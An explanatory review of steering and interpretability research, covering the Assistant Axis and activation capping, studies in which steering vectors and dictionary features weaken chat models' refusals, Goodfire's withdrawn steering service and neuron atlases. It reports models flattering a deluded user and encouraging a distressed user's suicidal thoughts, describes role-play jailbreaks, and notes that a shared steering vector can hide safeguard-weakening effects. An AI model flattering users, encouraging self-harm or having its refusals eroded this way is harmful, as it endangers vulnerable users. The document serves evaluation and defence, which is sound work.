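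## The Assistant Axis: a steering method with paper, code and demonstration

Most control vectors on Hugging Face come without systematic tests. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method meant to keep a chat model in character as a helpful assistant, along with experiments, code, vectors and a browser demonstration.

Language models learn to imitate many kinds of speakers from their training text, so a chat model that developers have trained to play the assistant can also play a pirate or an oracle. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where the assistant sits among these characters inside the model, and how firmly it stays there.

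### Finding the axis

The researchers listed 275 roles, from editor to leviathan. For each role, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play it, which gave 1,200 responses per model. A separate language model discarded the responses that didn't really play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get each model's vector for that role. They also recorded each model's answers to the same questions when it responded as itself.

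Principal component analysis then gave the main direction along which the roles differ. In all three models, it runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The model's default replies lie almost at the professional end. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default is 0.03 from the nearest end in this direction, and at least 0.27 from either end in each of the next nine directions.

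The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

The Assistant Axis, computed as a difference of means, is close to the main direction of variation among roles, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for new models, because the roles in another model might vary mainly along a different direction.

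Activations with a high projection onto the axis resemble the model's default replies, while those with a low projection resemble the average character. Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real one, but when steered away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. At extreme steering strengths, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

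Lu and colleagues also added the axis to the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to be assistants, and had them continue the phrase "My job is to". The continuations described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. Chat training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model already knew.

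### How conversations drift

To see whether models stay at the assistant end, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This *persona drift* occurred in all three target models, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

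The measurements only partly support the slow build-up that the word "drift" suggests. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but it predicted poorly how far that reply would move from the previous one (R² of 0.10). Much of the drift may therefore come from users' messages changing over the conversation, with the model responding to each one. Drift can also reverse. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of insider information, but Qwen returned to the assistant range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

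Drift matters because characters far from the assistant are more likely to help with harmful requests. The researchers combined 2,750 role-playing openings with 440 harmful questions. The model's position on the axis after the opening correlated with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it gave them only in some roles. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. An alarm based on the axis would therefore also go off for many harmless characters.

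### Capping the projection

The simplest remedy is to add the axis to every activation, but Anthropic warns that constant steering could harm a model's capabilities. Lu and colleagues instead set a floor τ and intervene only below it. If h is the activation and v is the axis scaled to length 1, then

h' = h, if h·v ≥ τ

h' = h + (τ − h·v)v, if h·v < τ

The second line raises the component along the axis to exactly τ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For example, let v = (0, 0, 1) and τ = 2, and compare capping with adding 3v at every token:

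| Activation | Component along v | After capping | After adding 3v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | 4 | (3, 0, 4) | (3, 0, 7) |
| (3, 0, −1) | −1 | (3, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 2) |
| (3, 0, −5) | −5 | (3, 0, 2) | (3, 0, −2) |

The two methods give the same result only in the second row. Addition pushes the first activation further along the axis, which it didn't need, and doesn't push the third far enough. Clamping, as used for Golden Gate Claude, would set the component to 2 in all three rows, making the first activation less assistant-like.

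The researchers call the method activation capping, which is confusing because the method sets a minimum. The README of the code release, safety-research's *The Assistant Axis*, adds to the confusion by saying that capping stops activations from "exceeding a threshold". The published axis points towards the assistant, so setting a maximum along it would hold the model away from the assistant.

The choice of floor is also harder to follow than the formula. Lu and colleagues tried four percentiles of the projections in their role-playing data, and the 25th gave the best balance of safety and capability. They say this is roughly the default assistant's average projection. But the default assistant is near the top of the axis, so the percentile is presumably counted down from the top. To repeat the result, it is safer to load the released settings than to rebuild them from the description.

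With the floor at the assistant's average, capping also affects many ordinary replies. If these are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the floor and get a push, though usually a small one. Anthropic describes the method as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone, and the capability tests support that description better than the formula does.

### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

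The main safety test used 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful question with an instruction to play a character who would answer it. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions when the character instruction was left out.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each model. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by "roughly 50%" according to Anthropic's announcement. Applied to the jailbreak success rates above, even the larger reduction would leave between 26% and 35% of attempts successful.

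The researchers checked whether the method reduced capability on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8k for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved some scores. They chose the best setting by adding up the changes on the four benchmarks and weighing the total against the reduction in harmful responses. Because the published figures come from the same tests used to choose the setting, results would probably be a little worse on new ones. None of the benchmarks measures fiction or role-play, where a method that holds a model close to its default character seems most likely to do damage.

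The paper also replays several long conversations with capping. Without capping, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience, and told them they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, which eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reuse the original user messages word for word, so they don't show how a conversation would develop if the user were responding to the capped model.

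### What a visitor can repeat

Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026) shows the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or write their own. A scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" shows where each reply falls. When the demonstration opened, Chanin and colleagues invited people to try to break the capped model, which they said was "not unbreakable". Visitors who succeed can share their conversations.

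This is enough to check that capping changes replies in the way the paper describes. Measuring how often it does so, trying other layers or floors, or capping Qwen requires the released code and hardware that can run the model. The code includes settings for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma, for which the researchers published only the axis and the role vectors. The setting names follow the Python convention of leaving out the last number, so "layers_46:54" means layers 46 to 53.

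Researchers can also use the code to compute an axis for another model. The first of the five steps is to generate 1,200 responses for each of the 275 roles. A language model then has to judge all 330,000 responses.

A bare vector file contains a list of numbers and perhaps a label, a layer and a strength. The Assistant Axis release answers many more of the questions that a user might have:

| Question | What the release provides |
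|---|---|
| Who made it? | Five named researchers, three of them at Anthropic |
| How did they make it? | The prompts used to create the roles and the code for all five steps |
| Where does it apply, and how strongly? | Layers and floors for two models |
| Does it work? | Comparisons with the uncapped model on jailbreaks and benchmarks |
| What do the replies look like? | Full transcripts of the example conversations |
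| Where might it fail? | A list of limitations, including simulated users and no tests on frontier or reasoning models |
| May others reuse it? | An MIT licence, which allows almost any use |

The documentation also makes automatic labels unnecessary. The vector's Neuronpedia page has two conflicting labels, but the paper explains what the direction is. The Neuronpedia page gives the vector only for layer 40, while capping Llama requires directions and floors for layers 56 to 71. Someone who found the vector through a search could steer with it but not reproduce the paper's main result.

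### The Drift Calibrator and outside checks

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *The Assistant Axis* for its 2026 meeting, so reviewers have examined the argument, though reviewers rarely rerun experiments. Other researchers have taken up the idea of showing drift to users. On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia announced the Drift Calibrator, an interface made with the MIT Media Lab, on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

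The Drift Calibrator seems to be based on *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift*, a 2026 study by Media Lab researchers Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn. In an earlier project, *Neural Transparency*, the same researchers showed people a chart of a chatbot's traits, computed from its activations on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, and the chart increased their trust in the chatbot. For the 2026 study, the researchers made a version of the chart that updates after every message.

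They made difference-of-means vectors for six traits of Llama 3.1 8B, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They chose these over the Assistant Axis because they thought a single axis was not enough to judge a chatbot. The interface projects the activation at the end of the user's message onto each vector and displays the result as the model's current state. A second panel shows how a trait has changed over the conversation, and the interface highlights the trait that has just changed most.

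The study's 246 participants talked to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated its traits. One group saw no chart, one saw a fixed chart and one saw a changing chart. People with either kind of chart gave ratings closer to the internal scores than people without one, by about a third of a standard deviation. The changing chart outperformed the fixed one by a similar amount on the main measure. Only people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the model.

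However, a rating counted as accurate in the study if it matched the scores behind the display. The results therefore show that the display helps people agree with the scores, not that the scores are right. One participant ignored the display, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy. This counted as a large error because the internal empathy score was negative on every turn, but the replies may have been kind and the score wrong.

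Karny and colleagues checked their scores beforehand and found that they closely followed the level of each trait requested in a system prompt, with an R² of at least 0.90. But in simulated conversations, messages written to make the ordinary assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. A user relying on the display to notice flattery might therefore see little change.

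None of this tests capping, because the Media Lab interface displays activations but does not alter them. An independent test would run the released settings on jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues did not use to choose those settings. It would also include role-play and fiction among the capability tests. Everything required for this test is public except the new prompts.

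## Harmless-looking features that weaken refusals

Lu and colleagues designed their capping method to change how a model handles harmful requests, so they measured that change. Someone who shares a vector for Portuguese or tidier formatting has no obvious reason to test for it, yet several studies since 2025 have found that such vectors can make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse.

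### Features and random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 features from the public dictionary that Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model with one feature at a time and gave it the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Without steering, the model complied with none of the requests. Another language model judged the replies and counted gibberish as safe, so features that only made the model incoherent did not raise the compliance count.

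With a feature turned up, the model gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time on average. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request it normally refused, and 353 did so for at least five. A user could not have predicted this from the labels, since the most effective features included "brand identity", "providing a list of options" and "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility". A feature for Portugal made the model write in Portuguese, as expected, but also comply with requests it usually declined. The "brand identity" feature weakened refusals on a handful of requests even at the default settings of Goodfire's own steering service, which has since been withdrawn.

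The researchers also steered with random directions, which stand for no concept. These produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time too. Readable features gave no protection in this test, although people sometimes present steering with them as safer than retraining because the user can see which concept they are changing.

Features might do more damage than random directions at the same layer, despite the equal averages. The researchers added the features at layer 19 and the random directions at layer 16, and they had found random directions most harmful in a model's middle layers. In the one comparison with identical conditions, features were 1 to 4 percentage points worse, but that comparison used a single request.

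The figures in *The Rogue Scalpel* have also fallen. The first version, from September 2025, reported that random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and request. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives 1–13%. Weaker steering probably explains much of the difference. The first version's main test on Llama 3 8B added random vectors twice as long as the average activation, while a later test on Llama 3.1 8B used vectors three quarters as long.

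A steering strength of three quarters of the activation norm is still high. In the same model, Louapre's best strength for the Eiffel Tower was a little over half the norm. Someone who steers more gently should expect fewer broken refusals than these averages suggest.

The judge seems reliable enough for these conclusions. People checked 100 replies produced under random steering that the judge had called harmful, and disagreed with six. If the same error rate applied throughout, the true average would be about 4.3% instead of 4.6%.

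A bigger difficulty for users is that the failures are scattered. The most harmful feature broke 35 of the 100 refusals, and a feature that broke one refusal usually left most others intact, even for requests of the same kind. If a feature breaks five of the 100 refusals and a careful user tries ten of the requests at random, the user will see no failures about 58% of the time.

### Vectors for behaviours and formats

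Difference-of-means vectors can have similar side effects. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions to make vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. They gave the steered models the JailbreakBench requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

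On the plain requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest changes were a 57-point rise and a 50-point fall. Larger Qwen models changed more than the smallest one, although they were safer to begin with.

These effects would have been hard to predict from the vectors' names. The sycophancy vector made harmful answers more common, which is plausible, since a sycophantic model tries to please. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less common, as did one for opposing LGBTQ rights. The latter also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so someone who measured only harmful answers could have mistaken it for a safety improvement.

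Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied two vectors that a developer might use to make a chatbot more helpful. The first, a compliance vector, was meant to stop needless refusals. The researchers made it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply. The second was meant to produce answers in JSON, a format other programs can read. They made it from 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON. Both worked. In Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

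The researchers then tried 400 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench, without any jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

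The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result. The compliance vector is a refusal direction with the sign reversed, so it weakens refusals by design, and nothing in the example prompts limited this effect to harmless requests. The JSON result is better evidence of a hidden side effect, because a data format has no obvious connection with safety.

The measured size of the JSON effect depends on which judge counts the refusals. On SorryBench, a third set of harmful requests, the JSON vector lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 85% to 70% according to one automatic judge, but only from 90% to 85% according to another. For Llama 3 8B without steering, the two judges gave refusal rates of 25% and 86%. Comparing a new result with a published one is therefore meaningful only if the same judge scored both.

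### Two explanations

Earlier research found that many chat models have a *refusal direction*, which researchers compute by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. Adding this direction makes a model refuse more. A steering vector that points partly the opposite way could therefore weaken refusals by accident.

Li and colleagues argue that this is what happens. They calculated each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and compared it with the vector's effect on safety:

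effect = (A(1.5) − A(−1.5)) / 3

Here A(m) is the percentage of harmful answers at strength m, so the effect is the average change in that percentage per unit of strength. With one of the jailbreak templates, the similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it accounted for almost none with that template, but 66% on plain requests. These relationships are strong, but each is based on only nine vectors.

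Korznikov and colleagues looked for the same overlap and found almost none. The 30 most harmful features had an average similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, not far above chance, and the most harmful one had a similarity of 0.005. At that average similarity, even adding a vector three quarters as long as the activation would move the activation along the refusal direction by only 2% of the activation's length.

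The scattered failures are also evidence against a simple overlap. If a feature worked by making the model generally less inclined to refuse, the model would always comply with the most borderline requests first. A feature that broke one refusal would then tend to break others about as close to the borderline, but the researchers didn't see this.

The two teams used different kinds of vector, which may explain much of the disagreement. Behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) concern how a model responds to what people want from it, so their vectors could easily overlap with refusal. A feature for modal verbs has no such connection. Random directions barely overlap with anything in particular, yet they also break refusals, so overlap can't be the only cause. A large enough push in any direction may disturb the calculations that lead to a refusal.

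Xiong and colleagues suggest another way that steering could weaken refusals, which might apply to the JSON vector. Their two vectors changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal normally starts. A model steered to begin with a JSON bracket is less likely to begin with an apology, and it tends to continue as it began. This could happen whether or not the vector overlaps much with the refusal direction. The researchers also found that steering moved the activations for many harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones, but they illustrate this with a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

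To settle the question, someone could apply both teams' vectors to one model, at the same layer and the same length, and measure the overlap and the harm for each. If overlap and harm were still strongly related for behaviour vectors but not for dictionary features, the kind of vector would probably be the reason. If the relationship disappeared for both at high strengths, steering strength would matter more.

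### How much a repair restores

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the harm, removing the overlapping part of the vector should prevent it. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the repaired vector is

v' = v − (v·r) r

If the steering vector v is (4, 0, −3) and the refusal direction r is (0, 0, 1), then v·r is −3, so steering with v lowers the activation's refusal component. The repaired vector, (4, 0, 0), doesn't change that component.

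When Li and colleagues applied this repair to their vectors, the average change in harmful answers shrank by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B, so most of the effect remained. Similarity to the refusal direction therefore predicts the harm much better than it explains it, and the two teams' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. To explain the remaining effect, Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which the standard one is only one, or that later layers may rebuild what the repair removed.

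Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried a more elaborate repair. Instead of removing the standard refusal direction, they searched for a direction whose removal would restore refusals, keep the vector's intended effect, and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. These are the average shares of harmful answers:

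| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen 14B, but only 13% in Qwen 7B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering and brought Llama to within a point of its original level. On average, the vectors still had between 88% and 113% of their intended effect. False refusals rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level, even on harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous.

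This is good evidence that steering doesn't have to weaken refusals. But the search takes about 90 minutes on an A100 processor for each vector in the smaller models, and the result doesn't transfer well. The directions for different behaviours had similarities of only 0.24 to 0.84. When the researchers removed the average of the three from a sycophancy vector, the rise in harmful answers fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. It would therefore make sense for a vector's maker to repair it once and publish the result. All these vectors were differences of means. The method may work less well on dictionary features, whose failures are more scattered and seem less likely to share one direction.

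It may be easier to avoid the problem when making the vector. Xiong and colleagues made a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with willing replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 5% of direct requests, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. It refused 1% of harmless requests, still fewer than the 2% without steering. Under the automated attack, the rate of harmful answers was 76%, compared with 93% with the original vector and 73% without steering. The researchers call the study preliminary and report it for only one model.

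### Side effects on other behaviour

A vector can leave refusals intact and still change something else that matters. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark to look for such changes. It covers nine areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour, moral judgement and reasoning, with 18 datasets. They used five steering methods to reduce hallucination, bias or refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured what happened in the areas they had not targeted:

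side effect = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

The sum runs over the n tests outside the target area. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes more weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, the side effect is 10. A moderate total can therefore hide one severe change, so the separate scores are worth checking too.

Steering damaged social behaviour most, with some scores falling by up to 76%. This area covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so reporting only that a steered model still solves problems covers the area least likely to reveal damage.

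The side effects also varied between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers up to 28% to the left and Llama's up to 25% to the right. In Llama, steering against the kind of hallucination where the model contradicts a text it has been given also weakened refusals and made the model more biased. This happened even with *conditional steering*, which applies the vector only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for.

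Some of the interventions were designed to suppress refusals, and these had especially widespread side effects. The benchmark's largest numbers may therefore overstate the risk from an ordinary vector. The hallucination results are more relevant, because a user with good intentions might well try to reduce hallucination.

Siu and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard. Before choosing a layer and strength, they compared the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions with and without steering. They rejected any setting where the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was above 0.1. Without this filter, the side effects of steering refusals or hallucination often more than doubled, although the vectors also had more of their intended effect. The check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write whole replies.

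### What to test before using a vector

Hugging Face's file scans would miss the damage in these studies, but most of it would show up in tests that anyone can run on an open model.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with and without the vector | Weaker refusals |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | A model that seems safe because it refuses too much |
| Questions on knowledge and reasoning | General damage to the model |
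| Several strengths | A sudden change just above the recommended setting |
| Random vectors of the same length | Whether the direction or the size of the push is to blame |

The refusal test needs many requests, because a vector that breaks 3% of refusals will still pass a test with 100 independent requests about one time in twenty. The test should also include some public jailbreak prompts, because many of the vectors that Li and colleagues tested weakened refusals far more when combined with a jailbreak than on plain requests.

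A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test for harmful answers, so false refusals need a separate test. When Li and Kasneci stopped requiring their repair to keep the steering vector's effect and avoid false refusals, Llama's harmful answers fell slightly below the unsteered level, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

Results from ability tests can also be misleading. Li and colleagues describe general performance as virtually unchanged, but their results include a drop of up to 8.5 points for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 7B scored 22% on the same test before any steering. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%, and the test can't show much loss of ability in a model that starts at that level.

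Testing one strength isn't enough, because safety can worsen abruptly. With the original vectors in Li and Kasneci's study, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers to plain requests rose by 0.4 points at a strength of 0.5, 8 points at 1 and 24.4 points at 1.5. A user who tested a vector at 0.5 and later turned it up would have missed nearly all of the harm. Negative strengths also need testing if the user intends to apply them, because steering Llama in either direction made some jailbreaks more successful.

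Comparing a shared vector with random ones helps the user decide how to fix a bad result. If the random vectors break as many refusals as the shared vector, the steering strength is probably too high, and the user can try a lower one. If only the shared vector causes harm, the problem is its direction, and a repaired or newly made vector is a better solution. The comparison needs more than one random vector because their effects vary widely. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of 1,000 random directions broke at least five refusals. Testing one shared vector and five random ones at three strengths, on 100 requests, takes 1,800 steered replies.

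These tests are better at finding accidental problems than deliberate sabotage. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, a 2026 study, shows that a shared vector can pass a user's ordinary checks and still weaken a model's safeguards. People who share a vector could save each user some of the testing by publishing their own results, provided they state the model, layer, strength, requests and judge they used.

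## Goodfire: a withdrawn service and an atlas of neurons

The "brand identity" feature that weakened Llama's refusals comes from a dictionary that Goodfire trained for its steering service. The company withdrew the service in early 2026 but left the dictionary online. In November, Goodfire argued in a paper that researchers can study a model's neurons directly, which would make some dictionaries unnecessary.

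### What users could do

Goodfire's first interface opened in September 2024 and ran the chat version of Llama 3 8B. It suggested features that had influenced the model's reply. To find them, Goodfire subtracted the average score of all tokens in the vocabulary from the score of a token the model had written, then calculated how much a small change in each feature would alter the difference. Subtracting the average excluded features that raise the scores of many tokens at once. Users could set a feature anywhere between its highest recorded value and the negative of that value.

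One feature was normally enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing one often took several features. The dictionary contained near-duplicates, and Goodfire suspected that the model could restore a single feature after a user turned it down.

Later in 2024 the company opened Ember, an API for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its Auto Steer function chose which features to steer and how strongly, based on a short description of the behaviour a user wanted. Steering could also depend on the conversation. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* suggests a customer-service agent that offers bigger discounts when the customer is angry. Some users wanted to read features without changing them. To demonstrate this use, Goodfire built a classifier of financial sentiment from three features, including "partial ownership stakes", that was right 75% of the time.

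Goodfire was fairly open about the limits of steering. Its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows the model describing the Andromeda galaxy with a pirate feature turned up. The style changed fully at a strength of about 0.5. Most of the facts were still correct at 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and every factual claim was wrong at 1.4. The language model that graded the replies still gave high scores at 1.4, presumably because Goodfire had asked it only about coherence and pirate talk.

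Goodfire removed features it considered harmful from the dictionaries before giving users access. Together with dead features, these made up about 30% of the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B one. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features.

Goodfire's withdrawal notice of February 2026 covers both the interface and the API, and gives no reason.

### What people can still repeat

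Goodfire had put both of Ember's dictionaries on Hugging Face a year earlier. They cover layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The file for the 70B model, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, is 4.3 gigabytes, which corresponds to about 65,000 features. It is a pickle file, a format that can run code when loaded, but Hugging Face's scan found only three imports, all ordinary ones for loading arrays.

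The dictionary is small enough for a laptop, but Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, so most people would have to use a hosted copy. Neuronpedia had added the model and Goodfire's dictionary in November 2025, three months before the notice, and enabled steering on November 22. In July 2026, Neuronpedia's *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* still let visitors search for features by entering a prompt.

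Goodfire had Claude write its labels from examples across the whole activation range, and tested whether the labels distinguished a feature from others with similar labels. Neuronpedia generated its own labels, and some are useless. Its label for feature 45033 was "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", a mix of English, German and French words, with no score. Feature 44875 had no label on Neuronpedia.

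Someone who wants to rerun a study that used the API can therefore repeat only parts of it:

| What the study relied on | What someone can do now |
|---|---|
| A numbered feature | Find the direction in the public weights, if the API used the same numbering |
| A strength | Work out what Goodfire's units meant, then test several values |
| One of Goodfire's labels | Look for a feature with matching top texts |
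| Auto Steer | Apply the features and strengths it chose, if the study listed them |

*The Rogue Scalpel* ran its main test of 1,000 features on the public weights, so others can repeat it. It also reported a finding about the default settings of Goodfire's service, which nobody can check on the service itself. Results from the first interface, which used Llama 3 8B, are even harder to repeat. Goodfire's Hugging Face page listed six sets of weights in June 2026, and none was for that model. Researchers would have to train a new dictionary, and many of its features would probably differ from the originals.

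### Positive and negative activations

Neurons don't have this problem, because they come with the model. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had earlier started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

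Cammarata's estimate for a newer model, Qwen3 32B, is very different. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weaker activations the audit includes.

The sign matters because most newer models, unlike GPT-2, build a neuron from two numbers. In the notation of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a neuron with input x has the activation

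a = σ(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream. In Qwen models, σ is the SiLU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g is 4 and u is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If u is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron adds the opposite vector. If g is −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size, and the neuron has almost no effect. One neuron can therefore do two strong and unrelated things, depending on the sign of u, and a catalogue that mixes them will make the neuron hard to interpret. *GLUScope* (2026), an open-source neuron browser, shows separate text examples for all four combinations of signs and how often each occurs.

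Cammarata offers another reason why neurons can look less coherent than they are. During training, a neuron that detects one thing may start to detect a related thing too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find no connection.

### How the atlas describes a neuron

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the measurements behind this view on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, together with a public atlas of neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

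Tigges and colleagues first tested which activations matter. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, a description that covers only those extremes can still be a good guide to what the neuron does.

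They then traced which earlier neurons caused each of a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used the result, and grouped activations with similar circuits into *modes*. Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model uses the neuron in the same way in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception was a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. Because modes reflect both causes and effects, they avoid the main weakness of labels based only on activating texts.

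AI agents wrote the descriptions. An agent can run experiments on a neuron, whereas an ordinary labelling model reads one fixed set of examples. Tigges and colleagues then gave each description to another model and measured what it could do with it:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether the neuron is strongly active in a passage | 95% accuracy, compared with random text |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | The predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off |
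| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because a comparison with random text is easy on descriptions that are too broad.

The 73% is better evidence because, unlike a correlation, it gives the most weight to activations that the model depends on. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible repair in this test would undo 0.08 of that, then replacing the neuron's activations with predictions based on its description would undo about 0.058. The writing test is also demanding, since an agent can't produce record activations without knowing something that drives the neuron. But it doesn't show that the description covers everything that drives the neuron.

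### The neuron that writes "John"

Jasmine Shone, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic published two more posts about neurons on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) concentrates on what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so it works much like a steering vector that the model switches on by itself. Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which shows which words a direction makes more likely.

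Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Through its negative activations, it adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description covers when the neuron is active but doesn't mention John, so a reader couldn't tell from it why the neuron responds to both hacking and the Bible.

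Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding covers only single occasions, so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative. The figure may also depend on the lens. Anthropic researchers Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy text positions distort the average behind the Jacobian lens, and they offer an improved version.

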